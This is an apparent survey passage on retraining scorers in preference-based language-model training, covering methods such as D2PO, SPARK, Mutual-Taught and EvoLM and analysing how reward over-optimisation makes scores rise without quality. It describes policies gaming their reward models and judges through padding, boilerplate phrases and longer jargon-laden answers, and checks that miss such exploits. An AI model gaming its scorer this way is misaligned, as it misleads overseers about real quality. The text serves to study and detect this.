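Developers who retrain a scorer have to decide what to do with the old pairs, the old scorers and the old policy. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by pooling the pairs from all rounds, which gave the reward model 4,000 pairs by the fourth round instead of 1,000. Sampling a total of 1,000 pairs from across all rounds worked only slightly better than using the latest pairs alone, so most of the benefit of pooling seems to come from having more data.

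Old pairs could matter more when nearly all new answers have a rewarded feature, because few new pairs then contain one answer with the feature and one without, and this shortage affects the scorer's training too. If 20% of answers have lists, about 320 of 1,000 random pairs will have a list in only one answer. At 99%, only about 20 will. A pooled dataset would still contain the earlier, more varied pairs.

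Wolf and colleagues also tried combining all the reward models so far by averaging their scores, averaging their weights, or taking the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods matched pooling the data, and averaging the scores did little better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, the average score and the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round.

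The safest approach was to restart the policy each round from the original imitation-trained model and train it against the improved scorer. Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. That policy over-optimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four. With labels combined in the same way, a policy that restarted each time improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policy's failure to falling entropy, since long training had made its answers so uniform that further training could change little. Starting each round partway between the previous starting weights and the trained ones led to steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly still did not recover.

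Continuing from the latest policy changed both the starting weights and the reference policy. The starting weights probably mattered more, because the KL penalty was so weak. Iterative DPO usually continues from the latest policy too, so the result suggests that correcting the scorer may come too late to undo the damage. But the damage may be milder there, since DPO with an ordinary β rarely moves a policy this far.

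### When outside labels are scarce

Relabelling everything each round is expensive if people provide the labels. Singhal and colleagues' discriminator-guided DPO (D2PO) trains the scorer on a small number of outside labels and uses it to label the rest. In the four synthetic tasks, each run started with 1,600 correctly labelled pairs and added 1,000 to 4,000 more during training. The scorer, a reward model, learned only from these. Between additions, it labelled another 16,000 to 64,000 fresh pairs, and the policy trained on both kinds with DPO. On most tasks, the method requested outside labels for the pairs the scorer was least certain about.

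On a task that rewards including common words, D2PO needed about 100 externally labeled preference pairs to reach the reward that a policy trained only on such pairs reached with 300. D2PO also did better on two other tasks, but it showed no clear advantage on arithmetic.

Singhal and colleagues also tried other scorers. A separate DPO-trained model that learned only from the bought labels worked about as well as the reward model. When the policy's own implicit reward served as the scorer, training failed to converge on two of the four tasks and did poorly on a third. In that version, every pair that updated the policy also updated the scorer, so the scorer's training data included its own predicted labels. Singhal and colleagues suspect that these noisy labels contaminated the scorer, but the comparison can't separate this from the effect of using the same weights for the policy and the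 scorer. The self-scoring version did best on the remaining task, where the true reward is itself a difference of log-probabilities and so resembles the implicit reward.

The evidence from ordinary chat is weaker. When GPT-4 or a strong reward model supplied the outside labels for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, D2PO raised the score given by that labeller more than the alternatives did. But Singhal and colleagues found no consistent pattern on AlpacaEval 2.0, which they attribute to differences between their labellers and the benchmark's judge.

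### When the scorer and policy share weights

Outside labels are easy to get in mathematics and programming, since a program can compare an answer with the known one or run the code. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses these labels twice. First, it trains the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Then it reuses the same answers and labels to teach the same model to judge whether an answer is correct, choose the better of two answers, and repair wrong ones.

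The results were good. The first row of this table is for a vision-language model and the second is for a text-only model, both with about 7 billion parameters. Each figure is an average over several benchmarks.

| Base model | Ability | Before training (%) | GRPO on problems only (%) | SPARK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mathematics | 49.1 | 55.2 | 58.8 |
| | Judging answers | 42.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
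| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 51.2 | 51.8 | 56.6 |
| | Judging answers | 45.3 | 44.4 | 57.3 |

Part of SPARK's advantage in mathematics may come from its models' ability to check and revise their answers at test time. The 58.8% score appears to include this step. When Liu and colleagues let the GRPO model do the same, its score rose from 55.2% to 56.6%.

SPARK describes a feedback loop in which better judging gives the policy a better training signal. But the policy's reward always comes from the known answers, never from the model's own verdicts, so better judging can help the policy only indirectly, through the shared weights. This protects SPARK from a biased scorer, but it also means SPARK's success is not evidence that a policy and a learned scorer can safely train each other.

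Shared weights can also do harm. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) applied the approach to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter coding model. They trained it on 311 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, with rewards from unit tests, and tested it on 100 other MBPP problems and all 164 HumanEval problems. The baseline trained a small set of added weights, about 1% of the model, using GRPO alone. The SPARK-style version also trained those weights to compare and repair programs. The HumanEval and MBPP columns give the average share of single attempts that pass every test.

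| Model | HumanEval (%) | Held-out MBPP (%) | Training problems (%) | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 63.4 | – | – |
| GRPO alone, round 4 | 81.6 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 0.0023 |
| GRPO alone, round 5 | 79.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 0.0024 |
| SPARK-style, round 1 | 79.9 | 63.8 | 59.3 | 0.0003 |
| SPARK-style, round 5 | 77.1 | 62.8 | 65.7 | 0.0822 |
| SPARK-style, round 6 | 77.4 | 63.2 | 69.6 | 0.0957 |

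At round five, the last that both versions completed, the SPARK-style model had moved about 34 times as far from the original model as the baseline had, measured by KL divergence. It scored lower than the baseline on HumanEval and slightly lower on the training problems. Its training pass rate reached 69.6%, the highest in the experiment, but only in round six, which a server fault kept the baseline from finishing. During the SPARK-style run, the training pass rate rose by ten points while the HumanEval score fell by more than two. The model's programs shortened from an average of 185 tokens in the first round to 86 in the sixth, while the baseline's stayed near 180 through round five.

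Batjargal and Tomuro make only modest claims about these benchmark differences, because they ran one seed and the HumanEval gap at round five is about four problems. They put more weight on the change in KL divergence and the drop in program length, which were both large and steady. These show that the model changed, but not by themselves that it got worse. The SPARK-style version also took more training steps, because it trained on the extra tasks after doing everything the baseline did.

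More importantly, the experiment hardly tested whether the model could learn to judge. The repair task had twenty times the weight of the comparison task, and Batjargal and Tomuro left out the task of marking single answers as correct. Even at repair, the model did not improve. It fixed 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 after the sixth round. A biased scorer can't explain the decline, since the labels came from running the code. The more likely cause is interference between tasks that share the model's weights, which accurate labels do not prevent.

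### When newer answers count as better

Unit tests can't check answers in open-ended chat, so some methods derive the scorer's new labels from the training process. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, assume that a policy update improves the answers. After each DPO update, they have the old and new policies answer the same prompts, mark the new answer as chosen and the old one as rejected, and retrain the reward model on these pairs.

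The danger is easiest to see with the earlier example of a scorer that gives lists a bonus of 0.1. At β = 0.1, one exact update raises the share of answers with lists from 20% to 40%, although the answers are no better. In a random pair of one old and one new answer:

- only the new answer has a list in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of cases;
- only the old answer has a list in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of cases.

When a list could decide the comparison, the answer with the list is therefore marked as better 73% of the time. With the original bonus, it would have won only 52.5% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels learns a bonus of about 1, ten times the original.

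The same thing happens to the entire score. Suppose the update from $\pi_{t-1}$ to $\pi_t$ is exact, and someone shows us two answers *y* and *y′* to the same prompt, one from each policy. The probability that *y* is the newer one is

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_t(y|x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_t(y'|x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y'|x)}\right)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_{t-1}(x,y)-r_{t-1}(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

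With unlimited pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained to prefer newer outputs to older ones learns the old score divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. It therefore ranks the answers to each prompt exactly as the old scorer did, because genuine quality differences and bias are scaled by the same factor. In this ideal case, retraining only copies DPO's implicit reward into a separate network.

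Real updates are inexact, which can help or hurt. If an update mostly improves the answers, the scorer may learn what good answers look like in text it had never seen. But an update also changes answers in ways the old scorer did not reward. If they become more verbose or more confident, the new labels treat those changes as improvements too, and the scorer acquires a new bias.

### Do Mutual-Taught's safeguards catch this?

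Because an update can make a policy worse, Shi and colleagues add two checks. During each update they save several checkpoints and keep the one whose answers most often beat the previous policy's on 2,000 fixed prompts. They stop training if the best win rate is below 60%. They also discard pairs in which the new answer scores more than a standard deviation below the old one.

Both checks use the current reward model, whose score the policy has just been trained to maximize. An answer that exploits the reward model's bias scores higher and is therefore likely to pass. The checks can catch a failed update or an unlucky answer, but not a successful exploit. Other parts of the method offer some protection. Each new reward model starts from the original one instead of the latest, and its training data include pairs that the original labelled. A separate rule counters length bias by choosing the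 shortest answer among those that score above average.

Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that the loop never gets worse. They assume that the new labels are, on average, an unbiased guide to ideal answers, which is the point in doubt. They track the average score the reward model gives to ideal answers, but adding a constant to every score would raise this average without changing any rankings.

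The experiments are more encouraging. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and compared Mutual-Taught with iterative DPO under a fixed reward model.

| Policy updates | AlpacaEval 2.0, fixed scorer (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, Mutual-Taught (%) | Arena-Hard, fixed scorer (%) | Arena-Hard, Mutual-Taught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 33.6 | 38.4 | 30.3 | 33.9 |
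| 2 | 43.4 | 54.1 | 33.3 | 38.4 |
| 3 | 47.2 | – | 34.7 | – |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. Both methods used the original reward model for the first update, so Mutual-Taught's lead of 4.8 points at that stage can't come from retraining it. The lead may come from the checkpoint selection or a higher learning rate. In the second update, Mutual-Taught used a retrained reward model and gained 15.7 points, compared with 9.8 for the method that kept the original.

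GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, and results were less favorable on problems with known answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, fell from 75.2% for the original model to 70.7% for Mutual-Taught. Knowledge scores on MMLU also fell slightly, while scores for common sense and truthfulness rose. Iterative DPO had a similar pattern. The method's labels assume that newer answers are better, but on school mathematics, at least, the newer policy was on the whole worse than the original.

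The reward model improved from 84.7% to 87.0% on RewardBench, which has outside labels. All of the net gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose by 9.3 points, while changes in the two chat categories and the safety category cancelled out. The retrained reward model also helped a different policy. A single round of DPO on Mistral-7B gave a length-controlled win rate of 46.8% with the retrained reward model, compared with 42.0% with the original. The raw win rate rose by more, from 42.8% to 51.0%, which suggests that longer answers were part of the effect. Retraining on the loop's own labels evidently improved the reward model, so the ideal case above is too pessimistic.

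In ablations by Shi and colleagues, the policy's AlpacaEval result fell by 6.3 points when the reward model was trained only on pairs labelled by the original reward model. Two stricter filters, which followed the old scorer whenever it disagreed with "newer is better", gave slightly better RewardBench scores but worse policies. The useful pairs may therefore be those where the newer answer scored a little lower than the older one, because only their labels differ from what the scorer already predicted. Some of those labels will correct the scorer, but others will be wrong.

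A longer run shows how the assumption can fail. Shi and colleagues divided the same policy-training prompts into four smaller rounds:

| Round | Win rate over previous policy, by the loop's reward model (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5 | 34.7 |
| 2 | 67.3 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 65.1 | 44.9 |
| 4 | 57.7 | 40.3 |

In round four, the reward model still scored the new policy's answers higher in most cases, while the outside result fell by 4.6 points. Labels from this round would have trained the next reward model to treat the decline as an improvement. The 60% threshold stopped training in time, so a weakening internal win rate may be a useful warning. But this is a single case, and Shi and colleagues chose the threshold based on the first round of the same run. A policy that had found a strong exploit would have a high win rate and pass the threshold.

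### Scoring rules that change with the policy

A reward model's biases are hidden in its weights, so *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses written scoring criteria instead. In EvoLM, Qwen3-8B writes a short rubric for each question, and a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, which stays frozen throughout training, scores answers against it. The rubric writer and the policy share one set of weights, and training alternates between the two roles every 50 steps.

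The rubric writer earns a reward when its rubric makes the judge score a preferred answer above a rejected one. For a rubric *r*, a preferred answer $a^+$ and a rejected answer $a^-$, the reward is

$$0.7\,\big(J(r,a^+)-J(r,a^-)\big)+0.3\,F(r),$$

where *J* is the judge's score between 0 and 1, and *F* is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. The main source of pairs is again time: an answer from the current policy counts as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. Li and colleagues also describe two other sources. One pairs an answer to the real question with an answer to a question that the model guessed. The other pairs an answer written with a rubric in view with one written without it.

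Changes to the rubrics during training aren't checked against any outside judgment. The judge is frozen and can't drift, but the rubrics determine what it scores. If the policy's answers have been getting longer, a rubric that requires "at least five distinct points" will separate new answers from old ones and earn a high reward. A person can at least notice this by reading the rubrics.

The rubrics did become more concrete. After this training, 19.3% of criteria named a specific expected value, such as the correct area in a geometry problem, compared with 6.9% when the same model wrote rubrics without it. This makes scoring much easier for a small judge. But the policy itself supplies the expected value. If it makes the same mistake when writing the rubric and when answering the problem, the judge will reward the wrong answer and penalise the right one.

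The EvoLM policy averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for policies trained with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B and 66.7% for those trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1. EvoLM's lead over the Qwen3-8B rubrics comes entirely from two programming benchmarks, and it was slightly behind on average across the other ten. The programming gains are hard to dismiss because they can be checked. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended benchmark of the twelve, EvoLM scored 42.2%, lower than policies trained with the Qwen3-8B rubrics (45.9%) or the GPT-4.1 rubrics (45.5%).

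To isolate the effect of continued retraining, Li and colleagues also trained the rubric writer first and froze it while training the policy. This gave 68.0% or 68.3%, depending on the source of the pairs, so letting the rubrics change with the policy added about one point. That gain is uncertain because the frozen versions could not use time-based pairs. The paper also reports its main result inconsistently. In the text, the default is a mixture of all three kinds of pairs, but in the ablation table, the 69.3% comes from time-based pairs alone and the mixture scores 67.8%.

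A fixed reward model, Skywork-RM-V2, was far more accurate than EvoLM's rubrics on RewardBench 2 (86.4% against 46.0%), but it produced a much weaker policy, averaging 59.7%. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that policies over-optimise scorers that can't adapt. Over-optimisation may well contribute, but the inability to adapt can't be the whole explanation, since policies trained with fixed rubric writers came within one or two points of EvoLM.

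The best outside check on the rubrics used health and research questions for which experts had written criteria. GPT-4.1 ranked pairs of answers by the experts' criteria, and the small judge ranked them by each model's rubrics. The two rankings matched on 58.4% of health pairs and 59.3% of research pairs with EvoLM's rubrics, compared with 53.0% and 57.2% with rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B. Training on the loop's own labels therefore moved the rubrics somewhat closer to the experts' criteria, but the rankings still differed on about four pairs in ten.

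## Why does a rising training score not show that the policy has improved?

Most of the loops described so far raised their own scores, including some whose answers got worse on problems with known solutions. A score can rise because the answers are better or because the scorer overrates them more, and the number is the same either way. To separate the two, write the score of any answer as

$$S=Q+B,$$

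where *Q* is the answer's true quality and *B* is the scorer's bias, meaning everything in the score that isn't quality, random error included. Training favours answers with a high *S*. Such answers tend to be better than average, but they also tend to be ones the scorer overrates, so *Q* and *B* usually rise together.

### How much of a gain is real?

Suppose that *Q* and *B* have a joint normal distribution across the policy's answers, with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation *r*. If selection raises the average score by one point, average quality changes by

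$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}=\frac{\sigma_Q^2+r\,\sigma_Q\sigma_B}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2+2r\,\sigma_Q\sigma_B}.$$

When quality and bias are independent and vary equally, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. For example, if both standard deviations are 1, the best-scoring of four answers is on average 1.46 points above the mean score and 0.73 above the mean quality. The exact KL-penalised update also splits its score gain equally between quality and bias.

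In each row of this table, the score rises by one point. The last column shows how often the scorer correctly ranks two random answers from the policy.

| Standard deviation of quality | Standard deviation of bias | Correlation | Change in quality | Change in bias | Pairs ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.80 | 65 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 | −0.08 | +1.08 | 46 |

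In the last row, the bias harms quality, as it might if the scorer rewards padding and padding buries the useful part of an answer. The score still rises by a full point, but quality falls slightly. In this model, that can happen only if the scorer ranks the policy's answers worse than chance. Singhal and colleagues saw a fixed scorer come close to this during training, when its accuracy fell at times to about 50%. At 50%, the model predicts no real gain.

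The model makes some strong assumptions. It treats quality as a single number on the same scale as the score, and it assumes that training responds only to the score, so a point of bias is as easy to learn as a point of quality. In practice, adding bullet points is probably easier than getting more facts right, so the share of the gain that is real would be smaller. The normal distribution also keeps that share constant, so quality either rises or falls forever. Real policies can start in the first row and end up in the third, because the scorer's errors change as the answers do.

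### A gain that was all bias

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from contract and compliance review in which training changed a model's instructions, not its weights. The model had to find defects in contract clauses and explain them, and a second language model repeatedly rewrote its instructions. A judge checked whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's. The judge relied heavily on certain standard terms, and the rewritten instructions came to require a boilerplate opening full of them. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

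Wahi is reporting on systems he ran in production himself. The pass rates come from single runs on test suites of 9 to 100 cases, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But he says that repeating an unchanged run typically moved a result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

In another of his runs, quality collapsed while the measure improved. The system was rewriting the prompt of a code-quality judge to make its ratings match reference ratings, and one rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked the expected fields, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for every rating. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best.

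### Why don't fresh prompts help?

Developers often test a policy on prompts they kept out of training. This can reveal that the policy has memorised particular prompts or learned something that works only on them. But if the same scorer grades the new answers, any bias that applies to answers in general will raise the new scores too. For example, a scorer that adds 0.1 for lists will also do so on new prompts. Wahi likewise says in his framework paper that testing on new inputs can expose memorisation but miss a shortcut that works on the judge everywhere.

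Gains on held-out cases can also come from exploiting the judge, which is easy to overlook. On the largest suite in Wahi's production results, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 held out. Wahi considers this his one defensible claim of generalisation. The similar gains are some evidence against memorisation. But the same kind of language-model judge graded both sets, and a phrase that raised its scores on the 81 cases would probably raise them on the other 19. His boilerplate example would score just as well on such a test.

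### When does a second judge confirm a gain?

An obvious next step is to ask a different judge. Let the second judge's score be $S'=Q+B'$, and return to the case where quality and bias are independent and vary equally. Suppose *B′* has the same variance as *B*, is also independent of quality, and correlates with *B* at ρ. When selection on the first score raises it by one point, the second score rises on average by

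$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S',S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

If the two biases are unrelated (ρ = 0), the second judge's score rises by half a point, which matches the real gain. At ρ = 0.8 it rises by 0.9 points, which appears to confirm 90% of the gain when only half is real. At ρ = 1 it rises by the full point, the same rise a developer sees when the training scorer grades fresh prompts.

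The result is worse when bias lowers quality. In the last row of the table, if the second judge's bias has the same relation to quality as the first's and the two biases correlate at 0.8, the second judge's scores rise by 0.69 while quality falls by 0.08.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this. If every judge's bias has a correlation of 0.8 with the scorer's, the panel's average score also rises by 0.9, and a larger panel only makes that figure look more precise. Agreement between judges is evidence of improvement only to the extent that their errors are independent.

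Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far this holds on pairs of answers with known labels. Their main panel used five open-weight models with two judging prompts each, for ten judges in all. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. For *n* judges with average error correlation $\bar\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

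$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

which gives about 3.5 for this panel. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth fewer than five independent judges.

Stronger judges made fewer errors, but their errors were more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, with an average error correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas a majority vote of three independent judges with the same accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. Using models from different developers did not seem to help much. Among six frontier judges, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Pairs of one frontier and one open-weight judge had a correlation of only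 0.07.

These figures are correlations between wrong rankings, not direct estimates of ρ. In the equal-variance model, a ρ of 0.8 would produce an error correlation of about 0.62. Even unrelated biases would produce 0.11, because both judges tend to fail when two answers are close in quality. The example of 0.8 is therefore high but not absurd. The comparison is rough, because the frontier judges were much more accurate than the 75% the model implies. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the open-weight judges, the correlation between frontier judges hardly changed on one dataset and fell slightly on the other.

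Other studies also found that judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language-model judges and a different type of judge, though its data could not show why. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

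All four studies used answers that no one had optimised against the judges. Training pushes the policy towards answers that the scorer overrates, and two judges could share more or fewer of their errors on those answers than on ordinary ones. A low correlation between judges' errors on a benchmark is reassuring, but it does not guarantee that a second judge would catch the overrated answers the policy learns to produce.

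### Why can't scores from different rounds be compared?

If the developer retrains the scorer between rounds, the training score can rise even if no single scorer prefers the newer answers. Reward models learn from differences between scores, so adding five points to every score leaves the training loss unchanged but raises the policy's average score by five points. Retraining can also change the spread of the scores. In the ideal case of Mutual-Taught, retraining at β = 0.1 made all score differences ten times larger without changing any rankings.

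For example, suppose the first scorer gives the round-one answers an average of 2.0, and the retrained scorer gives the round-two answers an average of 3.0. The average score has risen, but if the retrained scorer gives the round-one answers 3.2, it rates the newer policy as worse. The developer can discover this only by having the same scorer grade both sets of answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made different reward models comparable by shifting each one's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and by adjusting their scale. This puts the scores in common units, but a retrained scorer may still reward different things from the old one, so the adjusted scores need not track a single notion of quality. Even when the same scorer grades both policies, the difference in their scores reflects that scorer's bias as well as quality.

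### How experiments measured the gap

An experimenter needs a separate measure of quality to see *Q* and *S* diverge. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models, by picking the best of *n* answers or by training with PPO, and recorded scores from both the gold judge and the smaller models.

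The smaller scorer's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple formulas describe the gain in gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-c\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-c\log d).$$

The constants *a* and *c* are positive and differ between the two methods. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*c*), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for *n* up to 60,000. Larger scorers had a smaller *c*, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger *d*. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

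They also derived the proportional split given above for the case where bias is independent of quality. In that case the gold score should always rise with the training score, so the decline they observed must have another cause. They attribute it to the policy moving away from the scorer's training data, and interpret *c* as mostly reflecting how the scorer becomes less reliable as this happens. They attribute part of the gap between the two scores, even early in training, to the steady loss from selecting on noise.

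This distinction matters for retraining. If *a* and *c* stay the same across rounds and distances add up, dividing the same total distance *d* among *k* retrained scorers adds *c d* log *k* to the final gold score. The steady loss remains, because the retrained scorers are as noisy as the first. The assumption that *a* and *c* stay the same is doubtful, since later scorers held up better in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

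The gold judge is also a model, so relative to human judgment its score is another *S′*. The smaller scorers had the same GPT-3 architecture and were trained on the gold judge's labels. If all of these models gave high scores to something that people don't like, true quality could have peaked earlier than the gold score did. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models are one reason their results might not transfer to real settings, and that their experiment does not capture errors in the labels.

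Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the main pattern with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold judge with 7 billion. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Best-of-*n* selection on the average score from five reward models still over-optimised in these runs. All five models had learned from the same flawed labels, so averaging could not be expected to remove every error.

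### The same pattern without a separate scorer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary DPO can over-optimise even on a fixed dataset, where it has no separate scorer to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

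As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. When β was low enough to allow a lot of movement, the best result often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The PPO formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted them about as well. The smallest model over-optimised soonest, and its implicit reward depended more on answer length than the larger models' did, which supports the suspicion that simple biases can be easier to learn than quality.

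For DPO, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the implicit reward predicted the labels had much relation to the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with a prompt that has three possible answers. If one label prefers the first answer to the second and another prefers the second to the first, the loss is lowest whenever those two answers have equal probability relative to the reference. With a uniform reference, a policy that gives the two answers 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on the third, however good or bad the third answer is, because neither label includes it.

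The policies trained only on fixed pairs, so the experiment does not show whether regenerating the pairs would have delayed the peak. The win rates also depend on GPT-4's preferences, so the true peak may be elsewhere.

### What later work has changed

True reward often rises and then falls, but it can also fall from the start. Wahi illustrates this with five possible answers whose initial probabilities and true rewards are known. The policy's average true reward is initially 0.31. One scorer overrates two rare, poor answers. Picking the best of *n* answers by this scorer raises the average true reward to about 0.68 at *n* = 8, but it falls toward 0.10 as *n* grows further. A second scorer overrates a worthless answer that the policy already gives half the time, so the average true reward falls immediately, reaching about 0.05 at *n* = 4. A developer who expects real improvement at first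 may therefore stop training too late.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of preference data limits the real gain. In their model, a policy that learns from *M* comparisons and moves a KL divergence of *K* from its starting point can improve average quality by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

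When a fixed scorer ranks regenerated pairs, the policy moves further and *K* grows, but *M* stays the same because the scorer adds no information about quality beyond what it learned from its original comparisons. Once *K* exceeds the logarithmic term, further rounds can raise the score but not the limit on quality. The model is highly simplified because it treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, whereas real scorers generalise between similar answers and can draw on information already in their base model.

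Experiments by Aouad and colleagues support the predicted dependence on data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The highest gold score each scorer could reach grew roughly with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. For the smallest scorer, log *M* without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and they used no human labels.

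Questions with known answers test the policy more directly than a gold judge does. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered only 4 that the original had got wrong. Its answers were on average 86 words longer than the original's, with more citations and more legal jargon.

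## What makes a held-out endpoint independent enough?

The legal model's decline came to light because the test questions had known answers. Most of what a chat model writes has no answer key, so developers need some other *held-out endpoint*: an outcome measure that plays no part in training the scorer, choosing pairs, updating the policy or selecting checkpoints. Over a training run, its reading *E* changes by

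$$\Delta E=\Delta Q+\Delta B_E+\varepsilon,$$

where Δ*Q* is the change in true quality, Δ*B_E* is the change in the endpoint's own bias, and ε is the luck of the sample. No real endpoint keeps the last two terms at zero. It is independent enough if they are small compared with the gain that the developer wants to confirm, so an endpoint that can confirm a 20-point gain may be useless for a 2-point one.

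### Five links between an endpoint and the loop

If the endpoint's prompts resemble the training prompts too closely, a gain may be real but hold only for prompts of that kind. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. Raising the share of Arena data in a fixed training budget from 0% to 30% and then 70% improved win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of similar prompts, with an estimated relative gain of 112%. Performance on other tasks improved little, so the Arena-Hard scores exaggerated the general improvement, though the models may well have become more useful to Arena's users.

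A second link is shared training labels. If the endpoint's judge also labelled the scorer's training data, as in Gao et al.'s and Wolf et al.'s experiments, the endpoint can't reveal errors in the judge's labels.

Model family also matters, because related judges tend to favour the same text, and a student can pick up its teacher's habits through preference leakage. Awuni and colleagues found that the composition of the judge panel changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a panel balanced across four families.

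Two unrelated judges can still share a rubric's flaws. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of how rewarding misbehaviour affects trained models, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to supply training rewards and to judge how harmful the resulting answers were. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash re-judged 300 requests with the same rubric and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Similar checks on three other measures gave values from 0.88 to 0.99. The results probably don't depend on a quirk of one judge. But if a rubric gives credit for something irrelevant, two judges who follow it faithfully will both give that credit.

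Finally, an endpoint loses its independence when a developer uses it to pick checkpoints or settings. In their self-rewarding experiments, Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 to decide when to stop each round. Its ratings of the final model would have been too favourable, because they had already been used to select that model.

### A gold judge that the policy learned to mislead

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* how badly an endpoint can fail when it shares labels with the scorer. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers in whole numbers from 0 to 9. This produced about 164,000 training examples for smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

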